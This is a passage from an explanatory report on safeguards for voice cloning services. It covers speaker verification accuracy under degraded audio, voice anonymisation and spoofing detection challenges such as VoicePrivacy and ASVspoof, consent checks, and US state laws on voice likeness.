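A blocklist of famous people's voices does not protect private individuals. The Consumer Reports employee whose voice the researchers cloned with ElevenLabs was not a celebrity, and neither are most people scammers imitate. Hassan's letter describes a New York man who went to prison in 2025 for helping to steal about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said the callers used AI to imitate a relative asking for bail money.

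Extending the list to everyone who wants protection would require a recording of each person's voice, or data computed from it, which raises its own legal questions. It would also make false matches much harder to control. With a million people on the list, keeping wrongful refusals to 1% under the same simple assumptions would require a false acceptance rate of about one in 100 million per comparison. A consent check avoids this problem because it compares the upload with only one live reading, no matter how many people it protects. ElevenLabs would protect private individuals better by requiring its voice CAPTCHA for every clone than by adding names to the list.

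## Speaker recognition under noise, compression and altered voices

Even if ElevenLabs required its voice CAPTCHA for every clone, the check would still depend on comparing two recordings, and honest users record in kitchens, cars and noisy offices. Researchers have tested speaker verification on such audio, mostly with models that anyone can download, and they usually report equal error rates.

### From clean speech to everyday recordings

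*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 openly released models on more than nine million pairs of recordings from 16 public collections. The tests were in 11 groups, such as short clips, distant microphones and different accents. The best model, W2V-BERT2, had an average equal error rate of 9.96%. A similar model had scored 0.14% on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard benchmark of English-language media speech.

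The 9.96% figure gives each of the 11 groups equal weight, so it doesn't predict the error rate of any particular service. A service whose customers all read into a good microphone for ten seconds would encounter few of these conditions. The effect of a single condition is more informative. In the table, the first row comes from Borodin and colleagues and the others from Shangguan and colleagues.

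| Models | Recordings | Change in condition | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet2 | VoxCeleb1-O | Clean audio to 26 degraded versions, pooled | 1.60% | 7.21% |
| Average of 18 | VoxCeleb | Three-second clips to half-second clips | 4.7% | 31.2% |
| Average of 18 | CN-Celeb | Three-second clips to half-second clips | 15.6% | 36.1% |
| Average of 18 | AliMeeting | Light to heavy overlap with other speakers | 4.8% | 17.6% |
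| Average of 18 | CHiME-6 | Light to heavy overlap with other speakers | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| Average of 14 trained on VoxCeleb | VoxCeleb, then CN-Celeb | English to Chinese media speech | 2.24% | 16.09% |

The results for short clips support the minimum lengths that providers set, such as OpenAI's five seconds of speech. Longer recordings may reduce errors further. ReDimNet2's developers reported an error rate of 0.29% on VoxCeleb1-O using whole recordings. Borodin and colleagues, who measured 1.60% using four-second clips, think the length explains part of the difference but did not test its effect separately.

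Noise and echo were not among the hardest conditions on average, but this group of tests used a single collection of recordings and the models' results varied widely. CAMP-Vox and IIC-CAMP share the same basic design, but CAMP-Vox, trained on VoxCeleb, had an equal error rate of 6.5%, while IIC-CAMP, trained on a collection of Chinese speech, had a rate of 23.5%. IIC-CAMP did better at matching Chinese speakers across different kinds of programme, with 16.9% against CAMP-Vox's 29.6%. Training data may therefore matter more than design, although the two models could also differ in other ways.

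The noisy recordings came from VOiCES, a collection also used for a 2019 competition. According to *The VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2019), the competition was meant to encourage research on distant microphones in noisy places. One team's entries, described in *USTCSpeech System for VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019* (2019), had equal error rates between 2.28% and 2.48% on the development recordings. That is well below CAMP-Vox's 6.5%, but the team had built its systems for this competition and tested them on different pairs.

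*Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025) found echo harder to handle than the other kinds of noise and distortion it examined, because echo resembles speech. One model, TitaNet-L, did very badly in all but the least echoing of the simulated rooms. This surprised the researchers because the model had been trained on audio that included simulated room acoustics.

The effects of telephone channels and compression are harder to isolate. The 26 degraded versions of VoxCeleb1-O include both, along with noise, echo, filtering and changes of speed, but the published figure combines them all. The versions are also simulated, and *InterBias-SV* (2026), which tests combinations of conditions, cautions that compressing and decompressing a file does not reproduce a wireless channel. The *InterBias-SV* software can also return the audio unchanged if compression fails, which would make a model seem more robust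 than it is.

The two hardest groups had little to do with sound quality. The 18 models had an average equal error rate of 27.36% when the two recordings came from different kinds of programme, and 24.76% on accents and dialects. Even the strongest models had rates of 26% to 27% across kinds of programme. This could be a serious problem for a blocklist that holds a politician's speeches if a user uploads a podcast interview with that politician. A consent check can partly avoid the problem by having the speaker read in the same style as the sample, as Microsoft advises.

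Tests of speaking style covered emotional speech, whispering and the raised voice people use in noisy places. Average error was lower for this group, and for recordings made years apart, than for short clips. None of the benchmark's 11 groups covers voices changed by illness, so it can't show how often a consent check would reject people who are losing their voices.

### Why the scores change

Even after training, speaker embeddings still reflect the microphone, the room and the compression to some extent. Borodin and colleagues describe one person's recordings forming separate clusters when they come through different channels. As a result, two recordings of the same person can be further apart than differences in the voice alone would explain.

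*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), which reports on a competition in disguising voices, shows that processing alone can make speaker recognition much less accurate. One team rebuilt recordings with a speech synthesiser but kept the data that represented the speaker's own voice. The equal error rate still rose from 3.29% for the original recordings to more than 22%. The organisers attribute the rise to acoustic differences between original and synthesised speech.

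Pitch helps tell speakers apart, so a network can reduce its training errors by relying on it. But a person's pitch varies with emotion, effort and age, and software can change it. The more an embedding depends on pitch, the less alike two recordings of one person will seem when their pitch differs.

A threshold chosen on clean audio may not suit altered audio, even when speakers remain easy to tell apart. Suppose that on clean audio same-speaker scores are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 and different-speaker scores between 0 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. If noise lowers every score by 0.2, same-speaker scores run from 0.4 to 0.7 and different-speaker scores from −0.2 to 0.2. The two ranges still don't overlap, so the equal error rate remains zero, but the 0.5 threshold rejects a third of same-speaker pairs. If shared recording conditions instead raised every score by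 0.2, the same threshold would accept a quarter of different-speaker pairs.

The 2019 VOiCES entries show the same effect in real systems. The competition measured a weighted cost of errors, once with the best possible threshold and once with a threshold fixed in advance. The team's system with the lowest equal error rate, 2.28%, had a cost of 0.265 with the best threshold and 0.400 with the fixed one, about 50% more. Another of its systems had a slightly higher equal error rate, 2.46%, but its cost rose only from 0.269 to 0.285, so a service with a fixed threshold would have done better with that system.

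### The VoicePrivacy Challenges

People often have good reasons to hide who is speaking. A call centre, for example, may want another company to analyse its calls without learning who the callers are. Since 2020 the VoicePrivacy Challenges have invited researchers to build software that disguises a voice but preserves the words. The 2024 and 2026 challenges also require it to preserve the speaker's emotion.

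The organisers measure privacy by trying to match disguised recordings to known speakers. A high equal error rate indicates strong privacy, and 50% means the matching is no better than guessing. They also use speech recognition to count the words the disguise has made unrecognisable.

In 2020 the organisers tried three ways of matching disguised recordings to known speakers. First, a recogniser trained on ordinary speech compared each disguised recording with ordinary recordings of the speakers. In a harder test of the disguise, the organisers also put the known speakers' recordings through the same software. Finally, they retrained the recogniser on disguised speech.

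*The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* concludes that testing voice disguise systems with a recogniser trained on original speech "leads to a false impression of protection". Against such a recogniser, several systems had equal error rates above 50%, which looked like complete protection. When the organisers retrained the recogniser for six of the systems, the rates for all six fell substantially, closer to the rate for undisguised speech. One system lost almost all its protection even without retraining. Once the known recordings had the same disguise, its rate fell from over 50% to 3.75%, compared with 3.29% for undisguised speech. The system had changed the voices, but they still differed from one another.

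Later challenges therefore ranked entries using a retrained recogniser. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, warn that a poorly trained recogniser can still make a disguise look more effective than it is, and say the organisers would check the recognisers.

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 36 systems for disguising voices. Six raised the equal error rate of speaker recognition to at least 40%, compared with 4.6% for undisguised speech, though two of the six had broken the rules. The highest rate, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribed the speech and had a synthesiser read out the text. It preserved most of the words but little of the emotion. Software recognised the speaker's emotion 31% of the time, down from 71%. Guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of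 the time.

Even these figures overstated the protection. In a follow-up competition, teams built better recognisers against seven of the disguises. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, report that the best recognisers reduced the equal error rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%. The best disguises still had rates above 25%. The organisers' 2026 paper is inconsistent about these rates, putting all seven disguises at 20% or more in its discussion but four of them below 20% in its conclusion.

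For the VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge, the organisers trained their recogniser first on about 9,000 hours of speech that software had converted from one voice to another, and then on speech altered by the particular disguise being tested. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, gives results for four example systems that the organisers supplied to participants. One uses signal processing, which changes the sound with a formula rather than a trained model. The other three use neural networks to produce the same words in a different voice.

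| Speech | Equal error rate | Words wrongly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.91% | 1.84% |
| Signal processing | 4.71% | 9.96% |
| Neural, from phonetic transcription | 16.85% | 4.31% |
| Neural, from audio codes | 14.33% | 5.90% |
| Neural, from speech recognition features | 21.28% | 4.44% |

The signal-processing system raised the equal error rate by less than one percentage point while making word errors more than five times as frequent. In 2020, an earlier version produced an equal error rate above 22% against a recogniser that had not been retrained. The two tests used somewhat different software and recordings, but retraining probably accounts for much of the difference in equal error rates.

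In the four-language part of the 2026 challenge, the retrained recogniser had a lower average equal error rate on speech disguised by one neural example system (2.37%) than on the original speech (5.54%). Its extra training on disguised speech in each language probably gave it an advantage that it lacked on the originals.

*LiveAnon* (2026), which describes a system for disguising live speech, notes that results from 2026 are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because the recogniser is stronger. The organisers also added comparisons between men and women, whose voices are usually easier to tell apart. *LiveAnon* reports results against recognisers trained on original speech and against recognisers trained on disguised speech, which shows how much of the protection survives retraining.

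Neither kind of recogniser closely resembles the one in a cloning service. The retrained recogniser is trained on speech from the exact disguise it will face, whereas a service can't know which software, if any, has altered an upload. But a service can prepare by training its model on many kinds of altered speech, so its error rate on disguised voices would probably fall between those of the two recognisers.

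Strong disguises are also less of a threat to a blocklist than their equal error rates suggest. A clone made from a thoroughly disguised recording of a president would have the replacement voice, so it could not be used to impersonate the president. Milder changes matter more because listeners may still recognise the speaker.

### Training on varied audio

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the kinds of audio it will encounter. Borodin and colleagues further trained the public version of ReDimNet2 on seven collections with about 64,000 speakers in total. They left half of the training examples unchanged and altered the rest with noise, echo, filtering, compression or changes of speed.

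The first attempt, which used only one collection, lowered the equal error rate on degraded recordings from 7.21% to 5.60% but raised it on clean recordings from 1.60% to 2.41%. With the threshold set at the equal error rate, the new model would reject 24 honest speakers in 1,000 on clean audio, up from 16.

Training for longer and on more collections removed this drawback. A model trained on all seven had rates of 0.79% on clean audio and 3.23% on degraded audio. A final stage with longer clips and a stricter training target lowered these to 0.35% and 1.99%. The public model reached 0.44% and 2.28% with only this final stage, so the earlier training on seven collections had added relatively little.

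The team degraded the test recordings with the same kinds of changes it had used in training. Improvements may be smaller for unfamiliar changes, as TitaNet-L's trouble with echo suggests. Borodin and colleagues say future work should use real telephone and internet calls.

### Calibration and quality checks

A service can also change how it interprets the similarity score, without changing the model. Calibration converts the score into an estimate of how strongly the evidence favours the two recordings having the same speaker. But *AMECxSV* (2026) notes that a single calibration for all recordings can't adjust to the language or length of a particular pair. It would treat a 20-second studio reading and a two-second telephone clip the same way.

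Some systems therefore also take account of the quality of the recordings. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a method that combines the score with the length of each recording, its level of background noise, and the length of its embedding as a mathematical vector. A simplified version with only the score s and one measure of quality q would be

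p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁s + w₂q + b))

The system learns the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b from pairs whose speakers are known. If it learns from equal numbers of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, p estimates the probability that the speaker is the same.

Suppose q is how many decibels louder the speech is than the background, and the system has learned w₁ = 12, w₂ = −0.1 and b = −3. A score of 0.45 then gives a probability of about 35% when the speech is 30 decibels louder and about 80% when it is only 10 decibels louder. The negative w₂ corrects for noise lowering the scores of honest speakers, so a middling score counts as stronger evidence when the recording is noisy.

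This adjustment would spare some honest users a rejection, but it would also make the test easier to pass for a stranger with a noisy recording. False acceptances will rise unless noise lowers the scores of different-speaker pairs about as much as those of same-speaker pairs. A service would have to measure both error rates on noisy audio before relying on it.

The quality measures can be wrong, particularly for short clips. According to *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026), conventional methods treat them as exact. The paper proposes also using an estimate of each embedding's uncertainty.

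A service can also decline to decide when a comparison is unreliable. *AMECxSV* describes methods that set such comparisons aside. This reduces errors among the remaining ones, as in the study of Japanese voice actors, but leaves some users without an answer. In a consent check, asking for another recording may solve the problem if a passing lorry caused the noise, but it helps much less if the user lives beside a busy road or has a weak voice.

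Any of these remedies may work better for some groups than for others. Tomashenko and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the recogniser in the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge had an equal error rate of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men on undisguised, clearly read speech. The overall rate was 4.6%, and a provider that measured only the overall rate might not notice that its check was rejecting far more women than men.

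### No public test of a commercial check

There appears to be no public, controlled test of how a commercial consent check or voice blocklist responds to changes in the audio. Consumer Reports and the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not systematically vary the audio in their tests, and PatientDesk published no separate figures for noise or compression.

Results from research models are only a partial substitute for tests of the commercial services, which have some advantages. The services can ask for 10 or 20 seconds of speech, whereas many research tests use clips of a few seconds. A blocklist can hold many recordings of each public figure, from different settings and years. Providers may also have trained their models on large private collections that resemble their customers' audio.

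In other ways, services are at a disadvantage compared with published tests. A service has to apply one threshold to good and bad recordings alike, whereas a published equal error rate uses whichever threshold makes false acceptances and false rejections equally frequent in each test. A consent check also has to recognise the words, so noise can make an honest speaker fail even if the voices match.

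The broad pattern probably carries over to commercial models. Very short clips and overlapping voices raised the average error in both of the collections where Shangguan and colleagues varied them, and there is no obvious reason why commercial models would be unaffected. The size of the effect is much less certain, and even the ranking of models can change between collections. The rankings of the 18 models on CN-Celeb and on one of the VoxCeleb tests had a correlation of only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A provider therefore can't assume that the model with the best published result will work best for its customers.

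Outsiders would find a proper test expensive because it would need many participants. Suppose background noise raises a service's false rejection rate from 2% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 590 people to read aloud in quiet conditions and another 590 in noise. Having the same people read in both conditions would reduce the number of participants, but limits on failed attempts, such as ElevenLabs's 24-hour wait, would slow the testing.

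A provider could run this test much more cheaply. Speechify, for instance, keeps each successful consent reading. With the speakers' permission, it could add noise or compression to copies of these readings, run them through its voice comparison at the threshold used in its live service, and count how many no longer match. Comparing the same copies with other customers' voice samples would give the false acceptance rate. Because the saved readings all passed the original check, Speechify would also need to recruit some speakers whom the check had rejected.

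## The ASVspoof challenges and the detection of replayed or synthetic speech

Even a voice comparison that handles noise well will usually accept a good clone or a replayed recording, because both match the real voice. A consent check therefore also needs evidence that a live human read the sentence, which spoofing detection is meant to provide.

In *ASVspoof 2021*, Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured how well speaker verification works without a separate check for replayed or synthetic speech. When the impostors were other people speaking naturally, their system had equal error rates of 2.8% to 7.6% in three tests. When the impostors were synthetic or replayed versions of the right voice, the rates rose to between 38.5% and 45.4%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, and voice clones have improved since then.

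### From 2015 to ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in spoofing detection that grew out of a conference session in 2013. The organisers give teams recordings labelled as genuine or fake, and later score the teams' detectors on new ones.

| Edition | What the organisers added |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Synthetic speech, and speech converted from one voice to another |
| 2017 | Replayed recordings |
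| 2019 | Speech from neural networks; simulated replay |
| 2021 | Transmission over real telephone systems; replay in real rooms; compressed audio like that on social media |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | Nearly 2,000 speakers with their own recording equipment; compression by neural networks |

ASVspoof 5 also included recordings altered deliberately to mislead detectors or voice comparisons, which generally made errors more frequent.

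The 2021 replay test covered nine rooms, three types of microphone and six distances, for a total of 162 combinations. Even the "genuine" speech came from a high-quality loudspeaker that stood in for a human talker. The detectors therefore had to distinguish speech played once from speech that someone had played, recorded and played again. The organisers concluded that replay in real rooms was hard to detect.

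ASVspoof 5 had no replay task, so its results don't show whether current detectors would catch a replay like the one that passed Resemble AI's check. The organisers have written about future editions but don't appear to have announced a sixth. The newer results come from other competitions and benchmarks.

### Scoring a detector

A spoofing detector also relies on a score and a threshold, but its two errors are rejecting genuine speech and accepting fakes. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers stopped using the equal error rate as their main measure, because a working detector needs a threshold fixed in advance and the two errors rarely cost the same. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, define a detection cost instead:

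cost(t) = 1.90 × share of genuine recordings rejected + share of fakes accepted

The weight of 1.90 on rejected genuine recordings comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording, since (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 10) = 1.90. A detector that rejects 2% of genuine recordings and accepts 4% of fakes has a detection cost of 1.90 × 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.078, compared with 1 for a detector that accepts everything.

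As in the 2019 VOiCES competition, the organisers calculated the detection cost at the best possible threshold and at one fixed beforehand. Among detectors that could use outside training data, the winner had an equal error rate of 2.59% and a cost of 0.075 at its best threshold, but a cost of 1 at the fixed threshold. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, and the fixed threshold was about −0.64, so it accepted every fake. The third-placed detector had a slightly higher equal error rate, 3.42%, but its cost rose only from 0.094 to 0.138. Rescaling the winner's scores fixes most of the problem.

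A second task combined spoofing detection with speaker verification. A system had to accept the right person and reject both other people and fakes of the right person, at a single threshold:

combined cost(t) = 1.58 × share of right speakers rejected + 0.16 × share of other people accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

The organisers' speaker verification system alone had a detection cost of 0.69 at its best threshold. The best combined system, which used one speaker verification network and 12 spoofing detectors, had a cost of 0.08. The cost is weighted on the assumption that fewer than 1% of attempts come from other people speaking in their own voices. A consent check may receive more of these attempts, so a provider would need to choose its own weights.

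### Unfamiliar synthesisers and altered audio

A detector can learn the peculiarities of its training recordings rather than features common to all fake speech. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that detectors with 99% accuracy on ASVspoof recordings had equal error rates above 50% on recordings from other sources.

The leading detectors in ASVspoof 5, a later evaluation, have a milder form of the same problem. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) had four of the top five teams run their detectors on recordings from earlier editions and on online recordings of celebrities and politicians. Error rates rose sharply, even on synthetic speech from 2015. The organisers also trained one detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. Even with the best combination, its equal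 error rate was 12.65% on the pooled recordings.

Two tests from 2026 used more recent synthesisers. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 102,726 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The fakes came from ten synthesisers, half of them commercial, and the organisers put both real and fake speech through random combinations of compression, noise, echo and other changes. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent synthesisers.

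Some detectors have very low error rates on large collections of recordings. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) tests a company's detector on 346,307 English and Chinese recordings from the SpeechFake collection. The test covers only open-source synthesisers, because SpeechFake's creators have not released its recordings from commercial services.

| Detectors | Test recordings | Equal error rate |
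|---|---|---|
| Four leading ASVspoof 5 entries | ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| The same four | 2015, 2019 and 2021 editions | 10.4% to 26.6% |
| The same four | Celebrities and politicians online | 6.9% to 14.7% |
| Best RADAR entry | RADAR, altered audio | 5.1% |
| RADAR reference detector, trained on 2019 data | RADAR, altered audio | 42.6% |
| Best of Sharma and Wang's eight | Ten recent systems, mostly altered audio | 29.0% |
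| Neural Defend | SpeechFake, English and Chinese | 0.56% |

Preparation probably explains much of the difference between 5.1% and 29.0%. The RADAR teams could train on any public data outside the practice set and knew that the organisers would alter the audio, whereas Sharma and Wang used published detectors without changing them. A provider that downloads a free detector and never updates it is closer to the second case. Even among the RADAR teams, the best detector in the practice round went from an equal error rate of 1.27% there to 5.67% in the final. Luong and colleagues caution that they simulated the changes to the audio. They have also not yet broken down the results by type of change, so it isn't clear how much noise or compression alone hurt detection.

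Sharma and Wang do give separate results. Compression in one format raised the best detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, while added hiss lowered it to about 18%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers altered the synthetic recordings but not the real speech. A detector that treated hiss as a sign of synthetic speech would do well in this test, but in a consent check it would reject honest people with poor microphones.

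According to *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), detectors may rely on faint high-frequency traces of the synthesiser, which compression and real-world noise can remove. Compression can also add misleading traces. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that compression by neural networks caused the most trouble for detectors and can make genuine speech resemble synthetic speech. They suspect that neural software for cleaning up speech may do the same. If so, an honest speaker whose laptop removes background noise might fail a consent check.

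### Genuine speech mistaken for fake

A detector with a fixed threshold can reject honest speakers. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an entry in another 2026 competition that caught all the fakes from other participants and accepted all the genuine speech in a public set. It then rejected 11.25% of genuine speech from a source new to the system.

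If a consent check had these error rates and 50 of every 1,000 readings were synthetic, the proportion the ASVspoof 5 organisers assume, it would catch all 50 but also reject about 107 of the 950 genuine readings. Roughly two in three rejections would therefore be wrong.

A provider can't avoid this by copying a threshold from a published test. *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) reports that the threshold at the equal error rate was −1.38 for a detector trained on one collection and 1.45 for the same design trained on another. The researchers warn that using such a threshold on unfamiliar recordings may cause many errors.

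*Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 2.08% for a system that combines spoofing detection with speaker verification. Its spoofing detector alone had a rate of 0.16% on recordings similar to its training data, but generalised poorly to other collections, including ASVspoof 5.

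### A limit on a detector's errors

Ordinary tests measure how often a detector fails on a particular set of recordings. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates an upper limit on how often the detector will fail when a recording changes at random within a stated range.

The method starts with a recording that the detector classifies correctly, such as a genuine one, and makes thousands of randomly altered copies. For each copy, the detector gives a probability Z that the speech is genuine, and it makes an error if Z is below 1/2. The limit comes from the Chernoff inequality, which holds for any negative number t:

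P(Z < 1/2) ≤ average of e^(t(Z − 1/2))

Each copy with Z below 1/2 has a positive exponent, so its term in the average is greater than 1. Every other copy's term is greater than 0. The average is therefore at least the share of copies that the detector gets wrong.

Kushnir and colleagues can't know the true average over all possible changes, so they estimate it from several batches of copies. They divide the largest batch average by a number below 1, usually 0.9, as a safety margin. They also calculate the chance that the resulting limit is still too low.

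In an invented example, the detector gives 99% of the copies a probability of 0.9 and the other 1% a probability of 0.4, so its true error rate is 1%. The best choice of t is about −12, which gives

0.01 × e^1.2 + 0.99 × e^(−4.8) ≈ 0.041

Dividing by 0.9 gives a limit of about 4.6%. The limit is correct, but more than four times the true error rate.

The team applied the method to one detector and 300 recordings from ASVspoof 5. They certified a recording if its error limit was below a chosen threshold and the chance that the limit was too low was at most one in a million. With a 1% threshold, they certified 98.7% of recordings against modest volume changes, 89.3% against a wider range of volume changes, and 37% to 39% against background noise.

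For the noise test, the team made 6,000 copies of each recording, compared with 20,000 for the volume changes, and often couldn't reach the required confidence. The detector therefore didn't necessarily fail on the other six recordings in ten. The team acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a loose limit or a weak detector.

The method can also set an upper limit on how often a detector mistakes a synthesiser's output for real speech. For six text-to-speech systems, the limits ranged from 14% to 52%. When the team trained the detector further on samples from each system, the limits fell to between 6% and 27%. Five of these six new limits did not meet the one-in-a-million standard for the chance of being too low, but that chance was at most about 0.4%.

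Each guarantee applies to one detector and to random draws from a stated range of changes or from a particular speech generator. The generator can be new to the detector, but the team needs samples from it, so the guarantee doesn't cover generators they haven't sampled. A low error rate per attempt also doesn't protect a service that allows unlimited attempts. If a detector misses 5% of clones and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 clones gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

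### Telling who is behind a synthetic voice

Most spoofing detectors are trained on examples of fake speech, so they perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds. Gerstner tried TitaNet, a speaker verification network trained only on real speech. A low similarity score could reveal a clone if the clone matches its target less closely than another genuine recording of the target does.

Gerstner measured the chance that a genuine recording would score higher than a fake. This chance averaged 91% for online recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians, and 98% for 46 people whose voices Gerstner cloned from video-call recordings. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, these figures would correspond to equal error rates of about 17% and 7%.

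That is much better than the 38.5% to 45.4% in ASVspoof 2021, but the clones were different. In the video-call test, Gerstner also had about two minutes of verified speech from each person, while a consent check may have only ten seconds. The approach also relies on flaws in the clones, so it should become less useful as they improve.

Gerstner's other experiment, on authorised use, relied on a cloning system that changes one person's speech into another person's voice but keeps the first person's manner of talking. Each of the 46 people spoke through a clone of their own voice and clones of the other 45, which produced 1,899 authorised recordings and 74,331 unauthorised ones.

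After enrolling a person from recordings of them driving their own clone, the original network also accepted other people driving that clone, which is the misuse it should have detected. Gerstner then retrained the network on 40 of the people so that it grouped recordings by driver instead of by voice. The results for the remaining six people were promising, but a test on so few people and one cloning system is limited evidence.

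The retrained network might help a service that lets people speak through their own clones in live calls. It would not help when a user types the text, because then nobody's manner of talking goes into the clone. It also can't show that the voice's owner agreed to the clone.

### Defences for a consent check

The available defences deal with different weaknesses.

| Defence | What it guards against | Main weakness |
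|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable phrase with a deadline | Existing recordings | A clone can read a new phrase |
| Comparison of voices | Another person reading in their own voice | Clones and replays are supposed to match |
| Signs of a live speaker | Replay, and some synthetic speech | Little evidence on short consent readings |
| Detection of synthetic speech | Clones | Unfamiliar synthesisers; rejection of honest speakers |

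Speechify's API now requires an unpredictable phrase, which makes old recordings almost useless, so the service can focus on detecting synthetic speech. A service that uses a fixed consent sentence also has to detect replayed recordings.

Replay detectors check for traces of a loudspeaker or a room, so they help only if the fake speech was played aloud and recorded. But ElevenLabs and Speechify both receive the consent reading as an audio file from a developer's software, and a file that never went through a loudspeaker has no such traces, whether the speech in it is genuine or fake.

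Other signs of life come from how the human body produces speech. *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) explores these signs in the hope that they depend less on which synthesiser made a fake. Its pooled dataset contains only English recordings longer than 14 seconds, but OpenAI and Speechify accept consent readings as short as five seconds. Some speakers and synthesisers may appear in both the training and test recordings, which would make the detector look better than it is.

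Detecting synthetic speech addresses the weakness that the phrase and the voice comparison leave open, but a provider has to keep the detector up to date. Kushnir and colleagues also tested two voice cloning systems. The average error limit was 1.5% for the system whose speech was already in the detector's training data and 42% for the other. A cloning provider can easily train a detector on its own clones, but it would also have to collect speech from competitors' services and open models, and do so again whenever an important new one appeared.

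Any test for live human speech will also exclude some people who can consent. Gerstner's experiments left out people who cannot speak and use a synthetic voice instead. Such a person may want to clone their old voice from family recordings, but a working spoofing detector would reject their reading because it is synthetic. The service would need another way for them to give consent, such as a signed agreement and a conversation with a staff member.

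## What the law requires of voice cloning providers

None of the laws discussed here requires a voice cloning provider to verify that a speaker agreed. Most make somebody liable if the speaker did not agree, often the person who published the clone rather than the company whose software made it. China comes closest, requiring providers to prompt their users to get the speaker's consent, but not to check that the users did.

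A service that never asks for consent would breach a duty to verify it, though nobody could sue the service for missing consent if every speaker it cloned had in fact agreed. If a service runs a careful check and an impostor gets past it, the service has met any reasonable duty to verify, but the person whose voice the impostor copied may still have a claim. Lawmakers often limit such claims to companies that knew consent was missing. This limit protects a careful service that an impostor fooled, and may also protect one that never asked for consent.

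### Tennessee's liability for tools

Tennessee's *ELVIS Act*, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices against unauthorised use. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, this protection extends to simulations, so the Act can cover a clone even if it contains nothing from the original recording. The person whose voice was used can sue, and the unauthorised use is also a misdemeanour.

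People can also sue whoever supplies the software. According to *The ELVIS Act*, an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must have made available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness, and must have known that the person had not authorised it.

A model trained on one singer's recordings and offered for download easily fits the second part. A service that clones whatever voice a customer uploads was not built to produce any particular person's voice, but a plaintiff could argue that the relevant tool is the individual clone, whose only function is to produce one person's voice. Chambers interprets the clause as covering developers and platforms that supply cloning tools, but says only that it "may" make certain providers liable. No published ruling appears to address the point.

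The knowledge requirement also favours providers. When a customer ticks a box to say that the speaker agreed, the provider has some reason to believe it, so self-attestation may protect the provider in court more than it protects the speaker.

### New York, California and Lehrman v. Lovo

New York and California mostly regulate the people and companies that use a voice. New York's Civil Rights Law forbids using someone's voice for advertising or trade without their written consent. California's Civil Code forbids knowingly using someone's voice on products or in advertising without their prior consent, and sets damages of at least $750.

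It is uncertain whether the California statute covers clones. In Midler v. Ford (1988), a federal appeals court held that "voice" in the statute means a person's actual voice, not an imitation, but it let the singer Bette Midler sue over a sound-alike under judge-made law. A clone resembles both an actual voice and an imitation, because software computes new sound from recordings of the real person.

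Since January 2025 both states have also restricted contracts for digital replicas, which include voice clones. A clause that permits a replica is unenforceable if the replica would replace work the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent them. The consent sentences that Google and OpenAI have speakers read don't describe any particular use. A studio that relied on such a sentence as its whole agreement with an unrepresented actor might have no enforceable permission to replace the actor's work.

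Lehrman v. Lovo concerns one of the services that Consumer Reports tested. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for clients they met through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. They allege that the clients told them the recordings were for research or internal tests, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let them pursue claims under the state's Civil Rights Law and consumer protection law, and for breach of contract. The judge dismissed their trademark claims and much of their copyright case. Copyright in a recording doesn't cover new recordings that imitate its sound.

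The Civil Rights Law claims depend on whether the actors gave written consent, and the actors don't have to show that Lovo had a duty to check. Most technical checks would also have failed on the alleged facts, because the two actors spoke in their own voices and a voice comparison or a test for live speech would have found nothing wrong. A consent sentence that mentioned a synthetic voice might have warned the actors. The ruling allowed these claims to go ahead but did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

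### The NO FAKES Act of 2026

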